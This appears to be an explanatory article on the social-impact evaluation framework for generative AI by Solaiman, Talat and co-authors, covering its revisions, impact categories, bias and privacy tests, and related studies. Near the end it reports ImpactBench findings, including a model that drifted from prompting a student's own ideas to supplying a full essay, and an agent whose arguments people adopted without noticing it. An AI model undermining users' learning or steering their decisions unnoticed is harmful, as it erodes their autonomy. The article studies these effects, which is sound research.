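# Irene Solaiman and co-authors on evaluating the social impact of generative AI systems

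## How the paper was written and revised, 2023 to 2025

In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), Irene Solaiman, Zeerak Talat and sixteen co-authors set out a framework for examining how generative AI affects people and society. Generative AI means machine-learning systems that produce content, such as text, computer code, images, audio or video. They posted the first version in June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A much longer version, with thirty-one authors, followed in June 2024, and Oxford University Press published the work as a handbook chapter in December 2025.

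Solaiman led policy work at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for download. Talat studies the ethics and politics of machine learning. Some of their co-authors also worked at Hugging Face, and others came from OpenAI, Microsoft Research, universities and civil-society groups. Much of the information evaluators need to apply the framework, such as training costs or the pay of data workers, is known only to developers, so it helped that some co-authors worked for them. However, those co-authors were also helping to set questions that their own employers would have to answer.

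### The state of evaluation in 2023

Solaiman and co-authors use "evaluation" broadly to mean any structured procedure, quantitative or qualitative, that produces evidence about a system or its effects. Examples include a benchmark of ten thousand test questions, a survey of newspaper readers, and an inspection of labor contracts.

In 2023, no official standard specified which social effects of generative AI to evaluate or how, and Solaiman and colleagues knew of no test suite devoted to these effects. AI researchers had some practice in thinking about them. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had introduced a "broader impact" statement, in which researchers describe the possible consequences of their work. EvalEval (2024), a research coalition that grew out of the paper, credits the statement with making it normal to consider negative effects on society. But these statements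 were written reflections, and NeurIPS authors had no common method for measuring the effects they described.

Models gained abilities faster than researchers could write tests for them, and tools made for earlier AI systems don't always work as well on newer ones. For instance, a classic method for checking whether a record was in a model's training data may work less well on language models.

Another gap was that developers would build a multilingual system and evaluate it only in English, an example that two of the co-authors, Gohar and Talat (2025), repeat in their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A system tested this way can fail badly in Amharic or Tamil without anyone at the company finding out. Solaiman and her co-authors cite the precedent of social media platforms, which missed moderation failures outside the wealthiest countries and the most commonly written languages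 because they gave too little attention to how well moderation worked there.

Developers often relied on tests they had built in-house. As an example, the paper cites OPT-175B, a large language model from Meta. If each company writes its own tests, outsiders can't easily compare models. A company may also, without acting in bad faith, end up testing what its model already does well.

By 2024 Solaiman and her co-authors had extended the complaint to the choice of tests. They argue that a developer's choice of evaluations will affect the values the model spreads once people use it. That seems right, since developers tend to fix what they measure. They add that evaluations also need to be evaluated, and that researchers publishing notable work at the leading AI ethics venues have not paid enough attention to the least powerful people in society. Some of the co-authors publish at those venues,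 so they are partly criticizing their own field.

Solaiman and her co-authors want policy bodies to standardize suitable evaluations for each kind of impact and coordinate them internationally, but they also hold that no universal evaluation exists and that what counts as harm depends on context. Gohar and Talat acknowledge that cultural and regional differences often call for local methods, which hardly anyone has developed. The group therefore standardized the list of things to examine and left most of the choice of tests open. They describe this accurately as a move "toward a standard approach", since it falls short of a standard.

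### Two levels of evaluation

Solaiman and her co-authors define social impact as the effect of an AI system on people and society. In practice they concentrate on active, measurable harm, so they give little space to the benefits of AI or to harms that nobody can yet observe. They interpret "measurable" loosely, though. For example, they include the effects of abusive content on its victims while conceding that trauma is inherently hard to evaluate.

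They then divide the subject by where an evaluator has to look. One place is what they call the base system, meaning a model and its components, such as training data, before it has a particular application. A language model might end up in a homework tutor, a customer-service line or a propaganda operation. Someone evaluating the base system doesn't know which, and can only examine the model's outputs, its data, and the records of how its developer made it.

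The paper has seven categories of impact that an evaluator can study at the system level: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labor of the people who prepare data and moderate content. A few of these stretch the word "system", since prompting a model can't reveal what its data workers earned. Gohar and Talat explain that in all seven, the harm comes with developing the system, whatever anyone later uses it for.

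Other effects arise only when people and institutions interact with the system, so evaluators have to study people. For example, they would need to study readers to learn whether synthetic images reduce trust in the news. The five society-level categories cover trust and personal autonomy; the harm AI does to marginalized groups, including violence; the concentration of power; creative and other work; and effects on the natural environment and the wider AI field. These effects depend heavily on how and where a company deploys the system, and Solaiman and her co-authors found fewer general evaluations to recommend for long-term effects, such as those on the economy.

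Evaluating base systems is useful because one model may underlie hundreds of products, and a developer who finds a problem early can fix it for all of them. But Solaiman and her co-authors write that defining harm in any application requires understanding the industry, the task and the end user, and a base system has none of these yet. A system-level result is therefore best read as evidence of a tendency. If a model associates nurses with women when a researcher prompts it in a lab, how much that matters will depend on whether someone uses the model to build a career-advice service or a spell-checker.

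A few months after the first version, Google DeepMind (2023) published a framework with three layers: what a system is capable of, how people interact with it, and how it affects the wider systems around it. To evaluate misinformation, for example, an evaluator would measure how often the model gets facts wrong, then study how people use it and in what setting, and then look for signs that false beliefs occur and spread. Solaiman and colleagues combine the last two steps under people and society. Their scheme is less suited to following a single harm from the model into the world, because the categories on its two levels have different names and don't match one to one.

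The framework does connect the two levels, however. The 2024 authors advise repeating a system-level evaluation, how well the system works for different groups, after safety filters are in place. This helps show whether the filters are erasing a community from the model's output. They give the same advice for a system being adapted to a high-risk use such as health care. An evaluator who follows the framework may therefore need to repeat the same test several times over a model's life, rather than finishing with the base system before moving on to society.

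### Workshops, a conference session and a year of reading

The categories came from two workshops with thirty experts. In the first, participants identified the social impacts of generative systems and decided how to sort them. In the second, they considered whether each category could be evaluated, by what methods, and what weaknesses those methods had. Participants could then opt in to authorship, so the paper's author list does not necessarily include everyone who took part.

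The group settled on the impacts in the first workshop and turned to measurement in the second, so the framework includes subjects for which there were hardly any tests to cite. If the group had started from the existing benchmarks, it would probably have focused more on stereotypes in English text and said little or nothing about crowdworkers.

The expert workshop also had a limitation that the group finds in other people's work. Gohar and Talat say that current evaluations commonly involve too few people from marginalized communities, who are often the people AI systems affect most. Thirty experts can't stand in for them. In June 2023, within days of posting the first version, the group took the framework to a somewhat wider audience at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The session was part of a track called CRAFT ("Critiquing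 and Rethinking Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency"), through which the conference tries to reach people in journalism, organizing, art, education and advocacy, but the thirty additional people who contributed there were also researchers.

A year of literature reviews followed. According to EvalEval, the group also crowdsourced existing evaluations and studied how researchers design and select them. This work led to the June 2024 version, by Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2024), which kept the same title. It is 56 pages long in the handbook's early record, has more than 380 references, and lists the contributors to each section. Fourteen people worked on bias and stereotypes, while Solaiman alone wrote the section on the widening gap in resources between rich and poor institutions. The closing credits name her as a contributor to all nineteen sections on particular impacts.

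### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The framework barely changed between the two versions. Their abstracts list the same seven system-level categories and the same five society-level ones, word for word. This is probably partly because the workshops got the categories right and partly because the reviewers spent the year filling in categories that already existed. The authors changed the paper's scope and detail, and how much they claim.

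The most conspicuous change concerns existential risk, the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. In 2023 the authors explicitly put it out of scope, which fits their definition of social impact, since no one can measure harm from such a catastrophe by evaluating an existing system. In 2024 they removed that statement but did not add a category for existential risk, so it's hard to tell whether they had changed their minds or saw no need to raise the subject. They come closest to it in the section on military use and weapons, where they note that a small number of evaluations test whether language models can help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a chemical or biological weapon.

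The 2023 version covers four modalities, or forms of content: text, image, audio and video. The 2024 version adds multimodal systems, which combine several of these, and sorts many of the recommended methods by modality, so someone testing an image generator can go straight to the methods for images. This sorting is the most useful practical improvement, and it also makes gaps in coverage easier to see. Under unequal performance across groups, for example, the 2024 version describes approaches for text, training data and images but has no separate entry for audio or video.

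In the 2023 abstract, the suggested methods "apply to all modalities", but a year later they apply to "listed generative modalities". Solaiman and her co-authors may have narrowed the claim because, after another year of reading the literature, they knew better how little of it dealt with sound and video.

The 2024 abstract also omits the 2023 announcement that Solaiman and her co-authors were building a repository to which AI researchers could contribute existing evaluations, arranged by category. Some of that work seems to have gone into the paper itself, through the crowdsourcing that EvalEval describes, and the second version does contain a large annotated collection of methods. But researchers can't add entries to a paper every month as they could to a repository, and tests for generative AI go out of date quickly. Gohar and Talat call the framework a "living document", meaning that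 others should extend it.

Finally, the authors added a warning in 2024 that evaluation cannot justify uses of AI that violate people's rights. This is easy to miss because the paper is largely about better testing. A government might test a surveillance system and find that it recognizes every ethnic group equally well. The system would pass a fairness test, but that would not help the people under surveillance. Without the warning, a company or ministry could work through the seven categories, publish respectable results and present them as permission to use the system.

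### From preprint to handbook chapter

Solaiman and her co-authors posted their drafts on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before formal publication. The first draft went up on 9 June 2023 and a revision on 12 June. An expanded version followed on 27 June 2024, in a file two and a half times the size of the original, and they revised it the next day. In July 2024 the co-author Usman Gohar announced on his website that the paper would appear as a chapter in an Oxford handbook (Gohar, 2024).

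Publication took almost another year and a half. The University of Amsterdam's catalog dates the chapter by Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems*, to 18 December 2025. Its title no longer includes the words "in Systems and Society". It has thirty-two authors. The one added since the 2024 version is Apostol Vassilev, who was an author in 2023 but appeared only in the acknowledgements in 2024. A bookseller listed the hardback of the full volume, *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI* (2026), edited by Engel, Hacker and colleagues, for 25 August 2026 at £175.

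arXiv now marks the preprint as withdrawn by Talat. The server's practice is to keep earlier versions of a withdrawn paper available, so the marking doesn't remove the 2023 and 2024 texts from the record. The catalog entry for the published chapter still has Talat as its second author.

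## Seven impacts that can be evaluated in the system itself

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* describes what to evaluate in each of the seven system-level categories, which methods exist and what those methods miss. Bias, sensitive content, unequal performance and privacy all concern what a model produces, so outsiders can at least partly test them by prompting it. They mostly depend on the developer's disclosures to evaluate energy use, financial costs and labor conditions.

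### Bias, stereotypes and representational harms

A system does representational harm when it depicts a group of people in a demeaning or distorted way, even if nobody loses a job or a loan as a result. Evaluators have mostly studied the groups that US and United Nations guidelines protect. Solaiman and her co-authors advise adding others where they matter, such as castes for a model trained on South Asian data. They also warn that harm can come from later choices as well as from the training data. For example, compressing a model so that it needs less computing power can increase the harm to underrepresented groups.

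One common method is the association test, adapted from a psychological test of people's implicit biases. Older language software represented each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers measured whether male words had embeddings closer to those of certain occupations than female words did. Companies often keep the internals of newer models private, so *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai and colleagues, 2024) used a test that uses ordinary prompts. The model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and must write a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" next to each one.

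*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the score is the share of career words that the model gives to men, plus the share of family words that it gives to women, minus 1. For example, a model that gives 80% of career words to Ben and 70% of family words to Julia would score 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no overall lean, and 1 means that the model followed the stereotype every time.

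Other tests, such as the CrowS-Pairs benchmark, compare the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences. For example, one sentence might say that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics, and the other might say the same of people who live in mansions. The test checks whether the model gives the first a higher probability. For images, evaluators may run a captioning system and study the captions, but the captioning system adds its own biases.

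Researchers call a bias measure intrinsic if it looks inside the model, at its weights or embeddings, and extrinsic if it looks at the model's output on a task such as answering questions. This distinction has become less clear. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, point out that a researcher can read the probability of the next word directly from the model, or ask the model to complete the same sentence many times and count how often that word comes next. With enough completions, both methods give about the same number, yet the first looks intrinsic and the second extrinsic.

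Solaiman and her co-authors list several limitations of these methods. Association tests assume attitudes common in society at large, which smaller groups may not share. Stereotype tests can flag facts, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in some population. Many tests treat groups as separate or binary, annotators disagree about who belongs to which race, and the law often restricts the collection of data on protected attributes. The researchers conclude that nobody can fully standardize bias evaluation, and ask evaluators to state which groups they covered. This is useful because a good result on gender doesn't show that a system treats castes fairly.

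### Cultural values and sensitive content

What counts as offensive, violent or indecent varies between cultures, and Solaiman and her co-authors say no model can be neutral about it. They suggest, for example, prompting an image generator about politics and sorting the results by the regions, parties and buildings that appear. Human reviewers can then judge what the model is biased toward. The topics that make up a culture are endless, though, so evaluators always have to choose among them. Most researchers also treat each country as having a single culture, usually that of its dominant group.

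Researchers usually measure hate and abuse by running a model's outputs through a toxicity classifier, which gives each output a score between 0 and 1. The standard classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

Toxicity classifiers miss coded insults and flag harmless text that names a minority. They learn from comments that people have labeled, so if a word such as "gay" appears mostly in the abusive comments, the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

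*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews further cases. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes scored the tweets of prominent American drag queens for toxicity, and many of the queens came out as more toxic than white nationalists did. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets, and all five were substantially more likely to mark African American English as abusive. If generative models are evaluated with tools like these, a developer could improve a model's toxicity score by making it avoid mentioning gay people or writing in a Black dialect.

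Relying on someone else's classifier also makes results hard to reproduce, as Solaiman and her co-authors warned. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a log of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, 232 went the other way, and a published ranking of 37 language models changed. Nobody will be able to repeat the rescoring once the service ends, which will happen on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

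Human reviewers can consider context, but reading hateful material all day harms them, so replacing the classifier with people moves some of the harm into the labor category. When sexual or degrading images of a real person are made without that person's consent, Solaiman and her co-authors want evaluators to involve that person.

### Disparate performance

Disparate performance means that a model works less well for some people than for others. Solaiman and her co-authors treat it separately from stereotyping, although people often call both "bias". For example, a speech system can fail on Scottish accents without ever producing a stereotype about Scots.

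The main technique is to break results down by subgroup. Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time for 90% of its users and 45% of the time for the other 10%. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. A buyer who sees only the average would conclude that the model serves people well, even though one user in ten gets more wrong answers than right ones. Reporting the worst-served group's accuracy (45%), or its ratio to the best-served group's accuracy (about 0.47), would reveal the problem.

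For text, evaluators can ask a model the same benchmark questions in several languages or dialects, or check whether it invents facts more often about some groups. For images, they can compare how realistic the model's output is across concepts. As of 2024, most such tests covered the languages with the most digitized text, so they were least likely to cover the people whom models served worst.

An older woman who speaks a minority language may have problems that don't show up in the results for women, for older people or for speakers of that language. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, so ten attributes produce 1,024 groups. If a test's 10,000 answers were spread evenly, each group would have fewer than ten, and a single extra mistake would move a group's score by more than ten percentage points. In practice the spread is uneven, and many groups would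 be empty. Solaiman and her co-authors acknowledge both problems and offer no general solution. An evaluator has to decide in advance which combinations matter, preferably after asking the people concerned, who may also define good performance differently.

### Privacy and data protection

A language model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them, including phone numbers and medical records. Researchers who have the training data can give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Without the data, they can only prompt the model and look for recognizable passages in its output, which is closer to what an attacker would do but finds less memorized text. Memorization becomes more likely with larger models, longer prompts and passages that occur many times in the data.

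A membership inference test checks whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models usually predict text from their training data better than other text, so unusually good predictions suggest that the record was included. The test is less reliable on language models, so a negative result could mean either that the record was absent or that the test was too weak to find it. Tools such as ProPILE help people find out whether a model is likely to reveal their own details.

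For image generators, evaluators measure what share of generated images closely resembles a training image. For audio, Solaiman and her co-authors suggest adapting existing fraud detectors to test whether a model can imitate someone's voice well enough to fool the detectors.

Counting memorized passages doesn't measure harm to privacy, because the harm depends on what the information is and how people expected it to be used. A restaurant wants people to know its phone number, but a patient who tells a doctor about an illness doesn't expect a chatbot to repeat it. Checking a leak can also intrude on privacy, since an evaluator who wants to confirm that a leaked home address is real has to look up where that person lives. Solaiman and her co-authors want communities, especially marginalized ones, to help define what privacy means for them. They also prefer that developers design in protections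 from the start rather than patch a finished model.

### Energy, money and labor

Trackers such as CodeCarbon and Carbontracker estimate the energy that a computing job uses and the resulting emissions. The basic calculation multiplies the energy used by the local power supply's emissions per kilowatt-hour. For example, a training run that uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours would emit 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide at 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, but only 5 tonnes at 0.05. Others therefore need both a developer's energy use and its emissions to make a comparison.

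The trackers don't cover chip manufacturing. A life-cycle assessment would, but it requires information that equipment makers and data centers seldom share. In 2024, Solaiman and her co-authors found no consensus on what belongs in an AI system's footprint. Outsiders can download an open model and measure the energy it uses per answer on their own machines, but they can't measure a training run that has already finished.

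Financial costs matter because they determine who can afford to build or use these systems. Popular estimates multiply computing hours by the hardware's rental price. These estimates leave out much of the human work and many costs that arise before and after release, and the prices they rely on change.

Outsiders can easily check how the price of using a model varies by language. Companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text such as a word or a few letters. The software that splits text into tokens needs fewer of them for languages that were common in its own training data. For example, if a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, a speaker of that language pays three times as much to say the same thing. An evaluator who looks at cost and performance separately would miss that such a user may be paying more for worse answers.

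The labor category covers the people who collect, clean and label training data, rate a model's answers and moderate its output. Developers often hire them through outside firms to do single small tasks. Solaiman and her co-authors point evaluators to existing standards, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute and the guidelines on data work from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. They also recommend recording who the workers were, what instructions they received, how much they earned and, for those who handled violent or sexual material, whether they had breaks, limits on exposure and psychological support.

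Outsiders can see very little of this. Outsourcing hides working conditions even from the developer, the law seldom requires disclosure, and workers without secure jobs take a risk if they document bad treatment. Companies that pay badly also have the least reason to publish their rates. Outside evaluators can assess working conditions directly only if they can reach the workers. A missing report on working conditions may itself be a warning sign, whereas if a bias test is missing, another researcher can usually run one.

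### Testing without a context of use

The framework assumes that evaluators can learn something useful about a model before they know how it will be used. This is easiest to accept for labor and the costs of training, since what workers were paid doesn't depend on how the model is later used. It is harder to accept for bias, sensitive content and unequal performance.

Solaiman and her co-authors concede that evaluating a base system gives only a narrow view of each impact, but argue that some patterns are unacceptable in any context. This argument is convincing for a model that recites a private person's medical records. It is weaker for milder patterns, such as associating nurses with women, which do harm only in some applications. Most bias tests measure such associations, so their value depends on whether they predict what happens when the system is used.

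The evidence mostly suggests that bias measured in embeddings is a poor guide to bias in finished applications. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), which Solaiman and her co-authors cite, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared an association test on embeddings with the bias of applications. They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and often found no correlation or a negative one, partly because the two measures covered different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with matching word lists. The association test then predicted bias fairly well in working out whom a pronoun refers to, but hardly at all in detecting hate speech.

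Lum and colleagues tested this more directly on seven chat models. They ran three context-free tests of gender and occupation, then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners. Among the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three context-free tests. It was the least biased on only two of the nine corresponding measures from the realistic tasks, fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random. The results of the realistic tasks didn't agree with each other either, so even a well-chosen application may not stand in for the rest. The models are old, and the study covers only one kind of bias.

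*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Lum and colleagues, but the two studies compared different things. The researchers, most of them at Apple, used the same measure of gender bias before and after giving a model instructions for a task, and found correlations of at least 0.94 in all four models. These correlations were across occupations within each model, while Lum and colleagues compared models with one another. A model that associates "engineer" with men before prompting will probably still do so afterwards, but this doesn't tell a buyer which of two models to choose. The size of the bias can change even when the pattern remains, as in Llama 3 70B, where simple prompting reduced the average gap from about 22% to 10%. The tasks were also benchmark questions, not real use.

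Newer models may associate a group with a stereotype without that association affecting their decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight models Chilean surnames that signal high or ordinary social status. Seven of the eight significantly associated the elite surnames with high status, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash the gap was 62 percentage points. But when the models scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, five gave the two groups practically equal scores, and the other three showed no consistent preference for the elite names. The applicants were fictional, and eight models are too few to estimate precisely the overall relationship between association and decisions. The main test also gave the models explicit scoring weights, which probably limited how much a surname could affect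 the score.

Bai and colleagues found that their prompt-based association scores tracked biased decisions better than embedding-based scores did. These studies support using context-free bias tests to decide where to look more closely, but not to choose the "least biased" model from a table of scores or to clear a model for hiring or medicine because it scored low.

### Defining a concept before measuring it

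A test can also fail because its makers never settled what they wanted to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social science measurement, like measuring democracy or ideology. One of them is Su Lin Blodgett, who is also a co-author of the social impact framework. They distinguish four levels:

1. The background concept is the broad set of meanings that people attach to a term, such as "demeaning text".
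2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to something observable. An evaluator might choose certain social groups and count passages that liken them to animals, objects or diseases.
3. The measurement instruments are the means of counting, such as instructions for human annotators or a classifier.
4. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. They criticize CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, another widely used stereotype benchmark, for this. Both define stereotypes only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization counts. The false alarm about lactose intolerance is therefore partly due to the lack of a precise definition, and more test sentences wouldn't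 fix it.

Privacy tests have the same difficulty. To measure how much training data a model repeats, an evaluator has to decide whether a copy requires 30 matching tokens or 50, and whether a translation counts, so two honest evaluators could publish very different figures for the same model.

Hartmann and colleagues applied this approach to Perspective. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions to annotators, however, required only one of these conditions. Users of the service were therefore measuring something broader than the public definition.

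An explicit definition also lets people without technical training take part. Someone with a disability who can't inspect a classifier can still point out that a list of demeaning phrases omits calling disabled people "inspirational". A definition also shows critics which meaning of a contested word the evaluator chose, though it won't end disagreement over the word. Wallach and colleagues admit that getting the field to work this way would take a lot of effort.

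Solaiman and her co-authors add that a test that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, so evaluators have to check it again whenever they use it somewhere new. This is hard to do for tests of base systems, because people may apply the results almost anywhere. An evaluator who picks a test from their lists still has to write down what "bias" or "privacy" means in that case, and for whom.

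## Five impacts that can be evaluated only in society

The five society-level categories in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* cover how a system affects readers, workers, communities and governments once it is in use. Solaiman and her co-authors divide them into twelve subcategories and, for each, suggest what to evaluate and how to reduce the harm. They don't do this systematically at the system level.

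### Trustworthiness and autonomy

The first category covers whether people can trust what they read and hear, and whether they keep control over their decisions and private lives. One proposal is to survey people in several countries repeatedly about how well they understand the output of generative AI and how much they trust it. For cloned voices, the questions would cover trust in the person imitated or in the institution that person represents. Repeating the survey shows whether trust is rising or falling, but not why. If trust in the news drops after a new chatbot is released, the cause may be a scandal at a broadcaster.

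As a mitigation, Solaiman and her co-authors suggest encouraging people to consider whether a post is accurate before sharing it. They are more cautious about technical remedies because users can get around watermarks, and AI-text detectors often flag non-native speakers' writing as machine-written.

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when one should question it. For text, the proposed test is to ask a model about things that don't exist and see whether it declines to answer. This measures the model's behavior but not whether a user would believe an invented answer.

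In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had fifty specialists in causal inference analyze a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists didn't know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Since both options were defensible, the trial shows that the specialists deferred to the agent, not that they made errors. It also suggests that surveys will underestimate reliance on AI, because people may not notice it in themselves.

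The third subcategory, privacy and sense of self, includes losses such as a damaged reputation or a missed opportunity. Solaiman and her co-authors find these losses hard even to list. They say asking people to opt in to data collection can protect them better than letting them opt out.

### Inequality, marginalization and violence

What the paper calls community erasure is a good example of how a harm can start in a system and grow in society. Suppose a developer filters toxic text out of a model's training data:

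1. The filter removes text that contains insults. Some communities have reclaimed these words and use them among themselves, so their own writing disappears along with the attacks on them.
2. The model sees less of the community's language and becomes worse at understanding and writing it.
3. Members of the community get worse answers. Some may switch to the majority's way of writing, and others may give up on the system and lose whatever opportunities it offers.
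4. If developers train later models on text that earlier models produced, the community's language becomes rarer still.

Testing each group before and after filtering can reveal the second step. For example, if accuracy stays at 90% for standard English but falls from 80% to 70% for a dialect, the filter has doubled the gap. Research supports the first two steps, and Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues also warn in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) that filters can remove some groups' content disproportionately. The later steps are more speculative. Solaiman and her co-authors say the long-term effects depend on how people use the system, and they propose no way to measure those effects.

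Removing the filter could expose the same community to more abuse. Solaiman and her co-authors recommend designing filters together with the people affected, hiring more representative moderators, paying them properly and supporting their mental health.

The second subcategory is marginalization through exclusion or inclusion. Inclusion can do harm when nobody has asked for consent, and some Indigenous groups have resisted AI projects. A model could score very well on a test of an Indigenous language because its developer took recordings the community never agreed to share, so better performance isn't always good. A lending system that looks fair today can also worsen a group's position over several years. One proposed mitigation is to include local researchers and credit their work.

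The last subcategory is abusive and violent content, including sexual images of children. Most evaluators can't test for these directly, because using real examples as reference material is often illegal. Specialist organizations such as the Internet Watch Foundation do this work legally. Solaiman and her co-authors want lawmakers to update the rules to cover generated images, which can harm a real person without showing that person's actual body.

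### Concentration of authority

Few companies and countries can build advanced AI, and those that can may use it to watch, attack or influence everyone else. To evaluate surveillance and military use, Solaiman and her co-authors suggest counting the devices sold or the systems deployed. They call this a "brute force measure". It is crude because it weights every system equally, though one that monitors a national telephone network matters more than a hundred that watch shop doors. The count also misses secret deployments, so the true number is probably higher.

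Developers can forbid surveillance and weapons uses when they release or sell a system. This does little to restrain a government that builds its own, so for that case the paper recommends additional protocols and joint commitments between countries.

A company can also spread its culture's norms without intending to. If a model works best in English, people in a country with another main language have a reason to use English with it, and those who don't know English are at a disadvantage. The paper offers little for evaluating this beyond the system-level tests of cultural values and a call for foresight. Solaiman and her co-authors recommend designing systems around the values of the people who will use them and preserving differences between cultures.

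### Labor, creativity and the environment

The fourth category covers creative ownership and work. If a developer gives evaluators access to a training dataset, they can use matching software to search it for an artist's work. Artists could also have a right to opt in or out of these datasets, but that right protects them only if developers comply.

Solaiman and her co-authors describe trials of AI's short-term effects on work that measure productivity as earnings per minute, so that both speed and quality count. Suppose a writer earns $12 for a text that takes 30 minutes, or 40 cents a minute. If AI cuts the time to 20 minutes and the text is just as good, the rate rises to 60 cents. If the faster text is worse and earns only $8, the rate stays at 40 cents.

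Such a trial can't show whether the employer will then need fewer writers. To find out, evaluators would have to track unemployment, pay and the kinds of jobs that appear and disappear. One proposed mitigation is a tax on automation, based for example on the layoffs it causes, which could pay for retraining. The authors acknowledge that technology that replaces workers is difficult to distinguish from technology that helps them, and that the tax might slow wage growth.

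The fifth category, ecosystem and environment, covers the AI field and the natural world. Evaluators can track the gap between rich and poor institutions by comparing how much computing power each sector and region has. Governments can narrow the gap by giving researchers access to computing power.

For emissions, Solaiman and co-authors recommend a common accounting system with three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, for example from a backup generator. Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those from making its chips. Scope 3 is the hardest to track because much of it is outside the developer's control. A global total also doesn't show who bears the damage, and mining and data centers' water use disproportionately affect poorer countries. Among other mitigations, they suggest publicly ranking systems by energy efficiency.

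### Why society is harder to evaluate

Solaiman and her co-authors acknowledge that they have few case studies for these five categories. Existing lists of AI risks cover many of the same topics, but most don't explain how to evaluate the risks.

The effects depend on how a system is deployed, so no single test covers every use. And the people with the most to hide, such as those running a covert influence campaign, won't cooperate with an evaluator.

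Measuring a system's impact can harm people. To find out whether a system harms gay or disabled people more than others, an evaluator has to know who is gay or disabled. The privacy categories are meant to protect this kind of information, and in some countries a leak could put people in danger. Solaiman and her co-authors ask evaluators to examine how they obtain consent and what its limits are, but some effects on small groups may be too dangerous to measure.

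They add that AI and social media have already influenced how people see society. Evaluators therefore have hardly any unexposed people to use as a comparison group, and this problem has grown since 2024 as more people have started using AI.

### A separate layer for human interaction

The Google DeepMind framework by Weidinger and colleagues makes part of this problem more manageable by using separate layers for capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Solaiman and her co-authors place both overreliance and unemployment at the society level, but researchers can study overreliance with fifty people, while effects on unemployment may take years to appear in national statistics. A separate interaction layer contains the questions that researchers can answer with experiments, often before a system is in wide use.

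The layer also covers effects that neither a model's output nor national statistics would reveal. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to believe false information in video than in text. A capability test might count one false claim in each format and so not measure this difference. Studying a system in a hospital or police unit can also show that staff use it in ways its developer didn't plan.

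But an experiment with individuals can miss an effect that is tiny for each person but large across a population, so the framework still needs the systemic layer. Weidinger and colleagues also concede that the boundaries between layers are gradual. When they surveyed existing evaluations in October 2023, they found few at the interaction or systemic layer, so their scheme, though better organized, had much the same gaps.

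### Measuring models and measuring people

In October 2026 a team led from the MIT Media Lab released ImpactBench, which tests whether models behave in ways that support or undermine people's well-being. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, defines 809 good and bad behaviors, each with three scenarios involving a teenage user and three involving an adult. The team ran every scenario on ten models, producing 48,540 conversations. Language models played the users and judged the results.

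The ten models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behavior only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a model began by asking for a student's own ideas and ended by supplying a complete essay, a change that a test with a single question would have missed.

However, no real students took part, so the test can't show that anyone learned less. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* warns that the scores come from stress tests and don't measure effects on users or how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. Outside experts' majority verdicts matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but the experts hardly agreed with one another on some behaviors. Despite its name, ImpactBench mostly provides evidence about models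 and is closest to what Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation.

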